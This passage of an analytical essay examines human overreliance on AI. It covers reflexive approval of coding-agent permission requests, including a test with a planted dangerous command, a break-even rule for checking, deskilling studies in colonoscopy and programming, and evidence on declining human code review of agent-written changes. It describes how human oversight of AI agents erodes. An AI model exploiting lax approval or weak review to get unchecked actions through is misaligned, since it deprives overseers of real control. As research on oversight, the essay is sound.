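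There are several reasons to doubt that individual people changed their strategy. Those who kept using the tool may have been different from the start. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the other 80 do, auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, about as much as in the study, without anyone changing their behaviour. The study's experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. And because the product asks for approval by default, some of the rise may come from people discovering the setting that turns it off.

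It's also unclear how much the extra interruptions achieve. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in the same data, with a subheading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". If missing context and corrections accounted for 32% of interruptions at every level of experience, such interruptions rose from about 1.6% to 2.9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work between a person's messages). Some of them supplied information the user had forgotten to give rather than catching a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

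The evidence does not include how many of the agent's mistakes got through under each style of supervision. If experienced users let fewer serious mistakes through per task, or no more than before while spending much less time, that would be strong evidence for Anthropic's interpretation. Even then, the finding might not apply outside software. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that the change in supervision may be slower or take a different form where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

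By August 2026, Anthropic was describing approvals less favourably. It reported that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggested that many do so by reflex. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so users who read carefully could also approve nearly all of them. To test whether approvals were reflexive, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

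Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had little to lose from a bad command. Under the break-even rule, paying little attention may have been sensible. But low stakes don't explain why they did worse as the session went on, because the stakes didn't fall. The testers may have become habituated, or concluded from dozens of harmless requests that the next would be harmless too. Researchers face the same ambiguity when scrutiny falls in code review.

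The experiment also shows that, under this rule, the worse people are at catching errors, the less reason they have to check. If a $10 check catches 13.6% of errors instead of 70%, the break-even rate for a $1,000 loss rises from 1.4% to 7.4%. If it catches 5%, the rate rises to 20%. A glance at a permission request costs much less than $10, so the break-even rates would be lower, but they would rise in the same proportion. People who had become careless could therefore use that to justify not checking at all. To avoid this, an organisation should calculate the value of a check using the share of errors an attentive person would catch, and then ask whether it can get people to check that well at a reasonable cost.

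### People who match their checking to the stakes

Interviews give a better idea of whether people check less on purpose. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 students and working professionals who regularly used generative AI to recall times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Participants described something close to the break-even rule: they checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were short of time, had little interest in the task or were confident in the AI. One said they would not use an output directly if the task was high-priority or high-value. Another had checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job.

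Some participants knew they were checking too little. One called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterwards. One said that when busy, they might not even realise they were accepting output without thinking. Another started checking again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. The interviews can't show how common unnoticed lapses are, because they covered only 12 people, who were recalling their own behaviour and couldn't report lapses they had never discovered.

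Dissanayake and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed a set of automatic checks, which alerted the participant to the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could finish each task, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

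Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, so they had not simply stopped checking. The efforts that failed did so at different stages.

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one extra check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
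| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the problem, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Two people who each ran one extra test could look equally careful in a usage log, even if only one of the tests could have found the mistake.

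The experiment also shows how much d can vary. Participants fixed only 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. Beginners fixed 17% overall, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If a $10 check had these success rates and a mistake cost $1,000, the break-even error rate would be about 6% for a beginner and 1.8% for an advanced programmer. At an error rate of 3%, it would be worth having the advanced programmer check the code but not the beginner. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on how many defects people fixed, which counts against the idea that heavy users become better supervisors through practice alone.

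People improved after seeing how their first three solutions turned out. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, while the share of cases in which they did any extra checking barely changed, from about 92% to about 91%. They seem to have chosen better tests and understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks, but it suggests that an organisation could catch more errors without asking people to check more often.

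One defence of the participants is that the stakes were low. One of them gave this reason afterwards, saying they would have checked more on a serious task. But people who knowingly accept a risk to save effort should be less sure of the result. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Many of them apparently believed they had checked enough.

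Participants had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. A person's sense that they are checking less than usual may therefore be a useful warning, while their confidence in the result is not. Time may be another clue. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

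### How people would know when to start checking again

The strongest objection to this view is that people who stop checking lose the information they need to judge when to resume. The break-even rule needs an up-to-date estimate of the error rate, and people get much of that estimate from their own checks. Someone who stopped for good reasons may therefore keep accepting AI output unchecked long after those reasons no longer apply.

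Suppose a worker handles 100 AI outputs a week, each mistake costs $1,000, and a $10 check catches 70% of mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, checking everything costs $1,000 a week and lets through mistakes that cost another $300 on average. Checking nothing costs $1,000 in mistakes, so the worker saves $300 a week by stopping. If a faulty update then raises the error rate to 5%, checking everything would cost $2,500 a week in time and missed mistakes, while checking nothing would cost $5,000. Each week the worker fails to notice the change would lose more than eight weeks of savings.

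How serious this is depends on whether mistakes become visible in other ways. An engineer whose bad code crashes within the hour has a reason to start checking again, but a wrong figure can sit in a report for a year without prompting anyone to check. People seem to depend heavily on visible failures. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came immediately after one with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from just six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive, but it raises the possibility that a single success is enough to undo the effect of a warning.

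A long run of good results is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 5% of outputs are wrong and each check catches 70% of errors, a person has about a one in six chance of doing 50 checks in a row without finding an error. If a check costs $10 and a missed error costs $1,000, checking is worth the money as long as more than one check in 100 would find an error. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below that limit, a person would need about 300 checks in a row that find nothing, because a system right at the limit would produce such a run only 5% of the time. With a $50,000 loss, the limit is one check in 5,000, and the person would need about 15,000 checks, at a total cost of $150,000. Few people will do that many before the model changes. Someone who stops checking high-stakes work because they have never seen the system make an error almost certainly has too little experience to justify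 stopping, unless they can also draw on test results or other people's records.

Defenders of the view can answer that the calculation should include the value of the information a check provides. Checking is then worthwhile when p × d × L + v > c, where v is the value of what the check reveals about later outputs. A check might not be worth $10 for the mistake it could catch, but could be worth far more if it uncovered a fault that affected the next thousand outputs. The value of this information would justify continuing to check a random sample after the error rate falls below break-even. For the worker with 100 outputs a week, checking ten of them would cost $100 and save $70 in mistakes, so the information would cost only $30 a week.

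After the faulty update, a sample of ten checks a week would still find an error only about once every three weeks, and one error would not prove that the rate had risen. Over those three weeks, the worker would lose about $7,000 more than if they had immediately gone back to checking everything. A larger sample would reveal the problem sooner but cost more. A worker who checked nothing would learn of the problem only when the losses came to light.

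## The view that the harm lies in lost skill and understanding

Checking a sample of AI output is useful only if the person doing it can recognise a mistake. On the third view of overreliance, people rely on AI too much when doing so makes them lose abilities they still need, even if every output so far has been correct. Suppose the software team's engineers accept a year of flawless code without reading it, and the break-even rule justified that choice. If they can no longer tell whether a change to the payment system is safe, they are still overreliant under the third view.

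The harm comes from overdependence and builds up gradually. *Agents That Teach* (2026) applies this view to software engineering, where programmers learn incidentally by solving problems at work. When an agent solves the problem instead, the code gets fixed but the programmer doesn't learn from fixing it. *Agents That Teach* calls the accumulated gap "knowledge debt" and describes the loss of skill as "invisible in the short term but consequential over time".

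### Why losing arithmetic to calculators may be different

People have given up skills to machines before, often with little harm. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic is a minor concern, because calculators are highly reliable, arithmetic is a self-contained skill, and mistakes usually do little damage. They call this narrow deskilling. They argue that LLMs could cause broad deskilling, a decline in connected abilities such as critical reasoning, writing and judgment. LLMs are not yet reliable across all these areas, so people can't safely leave the work to them. Someone whose critical thinking declines may also become worse at evaluating information from any source, including the AI.

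Better models weaken the point about reliability but not the point about connected abilities, which is harder to prove. If that second point is right, people who hand over their writing or coding will get worse at judging things in general, but the colonoscopy and programming studies described below each measured one specific skill.

Ibrahim and colleagues also argue against waiting for proof of harm. Little harm has been documented, partly because researchers lack good ways to measure overreliance on LLMs. Slow harms may also be hard to reverse by the time anyone notices them. If a company's junior engineers never learn to debug, the company may find out only when its senior engineers retire and nobody can replace them. This is a good reason to start measuring early, but a weaker reason to restrict the use of AI, because the same argument applies to any slow harm someone can imagine, real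 or not.

Experts rank overreliance differently depending on how they are asked about it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks over the next five years. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns, but 20th when they rated severity. Some of the difference may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list. The five-year limit could also exclude damage from lost skill that takes longer to appear.

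### Doctors working without the AI

The most direct evidence from working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After its introduction, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after.

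| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without it. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk found the results surprising and blamed them partly on overreliance.

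Besides starting to use AI, the clinics became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and either could have lowered the detection rate. The last row of the table gives some support to this explanation. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. For lost skill alone to explain it, the doctors' own performance would have had to fall by more than the AI could make up for.

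The clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would better explain why rates fell further at some clinics than why they fell at all four. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, but these were too rare for the study to reveal a modest change.

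Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off because they had become used to its prompts.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

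| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The decline in Poland may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the system. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill.

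The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill. The AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may have relied on it very little. The confidence interval for their results excludes a fall as large as the Polish one but allows a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for about two years on average by the final phase, so gains from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

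*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Budzyń and two of his co-authors have since described that study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to determine whether the effect is real. So far, there is modest evidence that doctors who use AI on some days do worse on days without it, and very little evidence that they lose the underlying ability.

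### Programmers learning a new library

AI might also prevent people from gaining a skill in the first place. To test this, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to do two short coding tasks with or without an AI chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the participants had used before. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts and on reading Trio code and finding errors in it.

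The AI users scored 17% lower, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). They were not significantly faster on average, though all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin believe this is how they learned.

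How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups based on screen recordings.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
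| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The first and last groups worked in nearly the same way, except that people in the last group asked follow-up questions to check their understanding. A record of how much code the AI wrote would not distinguish the two groups. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious or more capable.

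Other evidence supports this view. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI users worked faster but scored lower on the quiz. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of students using coding agents, likewise found that people could finish tasks without understanding the code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because people no longer have to think through each question they ask.

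In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but disputes the finding about speed. About half the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and the rest were 25% faster than the people without AI. He also questions the choice of GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available.

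His more important objection is that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they do more tasks. If AI users learn 75% as much per task, they would need to complete a third more tasks to learn as much in total. Whether the extra tasks make up the difference depends on what they teach. Someone who skims 20 parts of a program may know where everything is and still be unable to find a subtle fault in any of them. Goedecke himself suspects there is no substitute for working through code by hand.

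The experiment is also weak evidence about long-term loss. The session took about an hour and the quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it measured what people failed to learn that day, not skills they had lost. Participants had little reason to study the library, since they were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could, although Anthropic says in its own account of the experiment that they knew a quiz would follow.

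Testing people without AI can be difficult. Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of participants in their first pilot and about 25% in their second used AI when they weren't supposed to, even after explicit warnings. They had to move to a platform that allowed screen recording. An organisation testing what its staff can do unaided might need similar precautions.

### Measuring how much work people hand over

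Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a way to estimate reliance from a recording of someone's work. The offloading score is the estimated share of the steps in a piece of work that the AI tool saved the user. Software records the user's keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and language models divide the recording into steps. A model then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have needed to do the same thing without AI. If the user took n steps and the version without AI has m steps, the score is

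(m − n) ÷ m

Suppose a developer builds a feature in 12 steps, two of them with AI. Without AI, the work in those two steps would have taken ten, so m is 20. The score is (20 − 12) ÷ 20, or 0.4.

To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 experienced freelance developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a good measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. The one-hour group did score higher, averaging 0.451 against 0.308 (p = 0.018). It also kept a larger share of the AI-written code, but that difference could more easily be chance (p = 0.072).

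Both groups took about the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 in the one-hour group and 18 in the four-hour group. Judging by the averages, each of these steps saved roughly seven other steps under the one-hour limit and four under the four-hour limit. Counting how often people consulted the AI would not have shown this difference.

The score has three weaknesses. It gives a decision about a program's design the same weight as a few minutes of routine typing if each counts as one step. It also compares everyone with an average person, so an expert and a beginner who give AI the same work get the same score, even if only the expert could have done it alone. Finally, the version of the work without AI is a guess, although human raters considered more than 85% of the sampled steps plausible.

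### A threshold that depends on who is left out

A high offloading score does not show that reliance is excessive, so Padmakumar and colleagues also measured understanding. They asked each developer ten questions about how their own program worked, and had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 1. They treated an average of 0.33, the grade for a partly correct answer, as the minimum for adequate understanding. They set the threshold for overreliance at the offloading score above which they expected the average grade to fall below 0.33.

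Among all 40 developers, higher offloading went with lower recall only very weakly. The correlation was −0.145, so offloading accounted for about 2% of the variation in recall, and a correlation that small could easily be chance in a group of this size. But 11 developers had both moderate-to-high offloading scores and high recall. Without them, the correlation was −0.440, equivalent to about 19% of the variation. Padmakumar and colleagues based their threshold on the remaining developers.

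Leaving people out for this reason can create a correlation where none exists. Suppose 20 developers offload a lot and 20 offload a little, and in each group ten have good recall and ten have poor recall. The correlation between offloading and recall is zero. Now remove the ten who offload a lot and have good recall. Everyone left in the high-offloading group has poor recall, compared with half of the low-offloading group, and the correlation becomes −0.5.

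There may be good reason to treat the 11 developers differently. Five said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning the work in a back-and-forth with the model. They resemble the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked questions about the AI's code. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that high reliance is often appropriate when people use the tool to learn. One developer in the cluster had a score of 0.65 and still understood the program well enough.

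But they identified the cluster partly by its high recall, which is what the threshold is supposed to predict. A manager can't tell which group a new developer with a high score belongs to without testing their recall, and after that test the threshold is no longer needed. A fairer test would define learning in advance, for example by how often people ask for explanations, and then try the threshold on a new sample. Until someone does that, a high score is a reason to ask a developer about their code, but many high scores could be false alarms.

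The cut-off of 0.33 is also provisional. Padmakumar and colleagues chose it as an illustration and suggest setting it by testing programmers who have stayed productive over the long term. Recall of one program is also narrower than programming skill. A developer might forget how last week's program stored its data and still find a fault in it within minutes.

### Whether people still need the skill

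Losing a skill may do no harm if nobody needs it any more. Few sailors can find their position from the stars, but they have rarely had to since GPS became common. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about medicine in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They write that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as inspecting the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilot. In their view, it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is unavailable or misleading.

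Goedecke argues that companies pay software engineers to deliver working code, not to learn, so an engineer who avoids a much faster tool to keep learning is doing the job worse.

Whether a skill is obsolete depends partly on what happens when the tool that replaces it fails. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s but brought it back in 2015, partly because an attacker might disrupt GPS. A weekend sailor with a spare receiver has less reason to learn it.

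Unlike navigating by the stars, checking is a skill people need even while the AI appears to be working. The Royal Majesty ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned. Its crew could have managed without star charts, but they needed to compare the ship's reported position with other evidence and understand what a discrepancy meant. Shen and Tamkin similarly argue that an engineer who can't read code, find errors or understand the ideas behind a library can't properly review what an AI system writes. The AI users in their study did worst at finding errors.

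Losing this skill could also make it reasonable to stop checking. In the experiment with silent defects, advanced programmers fixed 57% of them and beginners 17%. If a check costs $10 and an uncaught error costs $1,000, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 1.8% for the advanced programmers and 6% for the beginners. If years of reliance reduced an advanced programmer to a beginner's level, and 3% of outputs were wrong, checking would stop being worthwhile only because the programmer had got worse at it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which people who lose the ability to solve problems also become less able to judge how far to trust the AI.

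The need to check AI's work doesn't justify preserving every skill. Engineers can judge code without remembering every function's syntax, and Shen and Tamkin expect that kind of knowledge to matter less than the ability to design a system. The argument would also be weaker if automated tests or a second AI system caught mistakes more reliably than people. Ibrahim and colleagues expect people to keep overseeing even very capable systems for legal and societal reasons, but a legal duty to supervise does not mean that the supervision improves the work. The case for preserving a skill is strongest where a mistake would be serious and no other check is likely to catch it. The software team might let its engineers forget how to write test code but make sure they can still follow a payment through the system.

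### Practising without the AI

Aviation has long faced the same problem. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights when their workload was low. Airlines could therefore keep using autopilot for most of each flight while pilots practised the skills they would need if it failed.

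Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately, since good results with AI could hide a decline in what doctors can do alone. Goedecke suggests that software engineers may eventually need to spend a fifth of their time studying their code by hand.

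The practice has to match the skill people will need. Pilots may have to take over the controls, so it makes sense for them to practise flying. An engineer who will mostly review AI-written code might benefit more from finding faults in unfamiliar programs than from writing routine functions unaided. Practising without AI on real work can also make the results worse. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 on days without AI than on days with it, so a hospital might prefer simulators.

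Regular work without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided after AI was introduced, far more practice than most organisations would schedule, and their detection rate in those procedures still fell. If the AI caused that fall, doctors may also need feedback on what they miss when they work alone.

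## Does falling scrutiny reflect better AI or habit? The evidence from code review

Whichever definition of overreliance an organisation uses, it has to work out why its people are checking AI work less. They may have adjusted to a more reliable system, or they may have got used to approving its work after doing so many times. The most detailed public evidence comes from software developers, whose code reviews leave a record.

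A developer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. In code review, a colleague inspects the proposal and approves it, asks for changes or leaves comments. Someone then merges an accepted proposal into the program. Coding agents now submit pull requests too. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, anyone can see who or what wrote a change, who reviewed it and when, and what they said about particular lines. Researchers can therefore follow the same reviewer for months and compare how people treat AI-written and human-written changes in the same project.

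Review records contain only what reviewers wrote, so someone who studies 300 lines and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who approves them without looking. Many reviews are also written by AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 changes written by AI agents. Of the changes that did have reviews, 59% were reviewed only by AI. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test. Counting every comment as human scrutiny would badly overstate how much people were checking.

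### Reviewers who approved more and commented less

*Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes on GitHub. They submitted 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. The researchers compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
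| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews left comments without a decision. Comparing halves instead of tenths gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

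The researchers think habituation under a growing workload explains this best. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). They argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reasons would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

That argument is weak. If the break-even rule for checking is right, people who have good reasons to trust a system should inspect its work less. Reviewers also write fewer comments when there are fewer problems to find, even if they read just as carefully. Suppose reviewers start by noticing 80% of the problems in each change and write one comment for each problem they notice. Either of two later situations would produce the fall from 1.01 comments to 0.79.

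| | Problems per change | Share noticed | Comments | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.26 | 80% | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| Later, if the code improved | 0.99 | 80% | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Later, if reviewers became lax | 1.26 | 63% | 0.79 | 0.47 |

The correlation also results partly from how GitHub classifies reviews. It records each one as an approval, a request for changes or a comment, so a person who moves from commenting to approving will tend to write fewer comments.

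Reviewers also took longer to respond, with the median time from submission to review rising from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the time a change spent waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading, but the increase suggests that reviewers had a backlog.

If reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, approval rates would have risen for both AI-written and human-written changes. To check this, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes from the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for AI-written changes and 37.8% for human-written ones. By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for AI-written changes was about ten percentage points higher than that.

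But better agents and habituation to agents could each have produced that gap. The comparison also uses monthly averages, because only 26 reviewers had enough data for a within-person comparison. It's unclear why approvals of human-written changes fell. Developers may have given agents the easier work and kept the harder work, which would make AI-written changes look better without anyone's standards changing. AI-written changes didn't get shorter over the period, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because short changes aren't necessarily easy.

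The best evidence that better agents didn't cause the rise in approvals is that approvals followed reviewers' experience more closely than the date. When the researchers estimated both effects separately for 343 reviewers, approvals rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for 46%. If better agents were the cause, the date should have mattered more. However, each person's experience grows as time passes, and half of the 400 reviewers had submitted 17 or fewer reviews, too few to separate the two effects with any confidence. Approvals would also follow experience if reviewers were learning where the agents are reliable.

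The researchers admit that the agents' code may have improved, and that rising approval would then be rational. Four of the agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers "lack a direct measure of agent code quality over time".

A later study found that human oversight had increased. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used the full history of 2,860 projects that had both AI-written and human-written changes. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that developers merged had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written changes.

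The two findings can both be true. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while *Habituation at the Gate* measured how the same people's reviews changed over time, mostly in earlier months. More changes may now be reviewed, but less closely. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their results depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had asked the agent for it. How researchers classify that developer determines whether independent review is more or less common for AI-written changes than for human-written ones.

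### Fewer comments per line on all kinds of code

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make a longer comparison in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes having developers explain AI-assisted work in audits. They studied 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They set apart 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, since those accounts use automation to submit work in bulk.

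Among the other accounts, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes by June 2026, and to 46% for changes with no detected AI use. The monthly totals can also be used to calculate how large the reviewed changes were and how many comments each received.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
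| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, and by almost the same amount in both groups. Most of the fall per line came from larger changes, which also explain the entire difference between 36% and 46%. Some of the extra lines may not have needed human review, because the count includes generated files and files copied from elsewhere. If the rest was ordinary code, reviewers were leaving fewer comments per line of it than before.

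The share of changes that people reviewed at all depends on how the average is calculated. In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of merged AI-assisted changes and 79% of the others. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each project by its number of regular contributors, both figures were 78%. A two-person project that merges a thousand changes without review lowers the first average far more than the second. The gap therefore seems to come from projects that merge many AI-assisted changes per contributor, not from a general tendency to merge AI-assisted work without review.

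A decline in both groups suggests a cause that affects all code. If reviewers had grown used to AI-written code, or had good reason to trust it, but only that code, comments on other changes should not have fallen. Larger changes, automated reviewers that catch problems first, or heavier workloads could have reduced comments per line in both groups. In the 332 projects that were active throughout, the number of merged changes per month rose by about half. Comments per line fell in those projects too, to 52% of the early-2024 level for changes with no detected AI use and 36% for AI-assisted ones, so the arrival of new projects with lighter review doesn't explain the decline.

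However, the comparison group almost certainly contains AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues detect AI use from traces such as an agent's signature, and many tools leave none. They estimate that at least 17% of changes involved AI. If AI also wrote much of the code in the comparison group, either habituation or recalibration to AI would produce a decline in both groups. Someone who gets used to quickly approving an agent's work may also start treating colleagues' work the same way. The decline is good evidence that people write fewer comments per line of code, but it gives little reason to prefer any one explanation.

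### Looking for habituation in reviewers' language

Habituation might show more in the wording of reviewers' comments than in their number. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed 10,104 human-written comments from the 11,429 reviews in *Habituation at the Gate*. They expected habituated reviewers to use a narrower vocabulary and more predictable wording, refer less often to specific code and suggest fewer concrete actions. None of the four measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience. The average comment was also about as long at the end as at the start, at roughly 17.5 words. Reviewers wrote fewer comments but not vaguer ones, which counts slightly against the idea that they had stopped thinking.

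Yu and colleagues then used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, with similar comments getting similar lists. They trained a small program to predict from these lists whether five consecutive comments came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's comments. Its F1 score was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the same type of program using the four simpler measures and a few related features.

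F1 combines two kinds of success. Precision is the share of the program's "late" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the late groups that it finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

so the score is high only if both are high. The program had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.88. In 1,000 groups of comments, about 550 would be late. The program would correctly label about 486 of them as late, but would also give that label to about 276 of the 450 early groups.

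A program that labelled every group late would have a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.71. The new method is therefore only slightly better on F1 than giving every group the same label, and the simpler measures did worse. Accuracy improves more clearly, from 55% with a single label to 66% with the new method.

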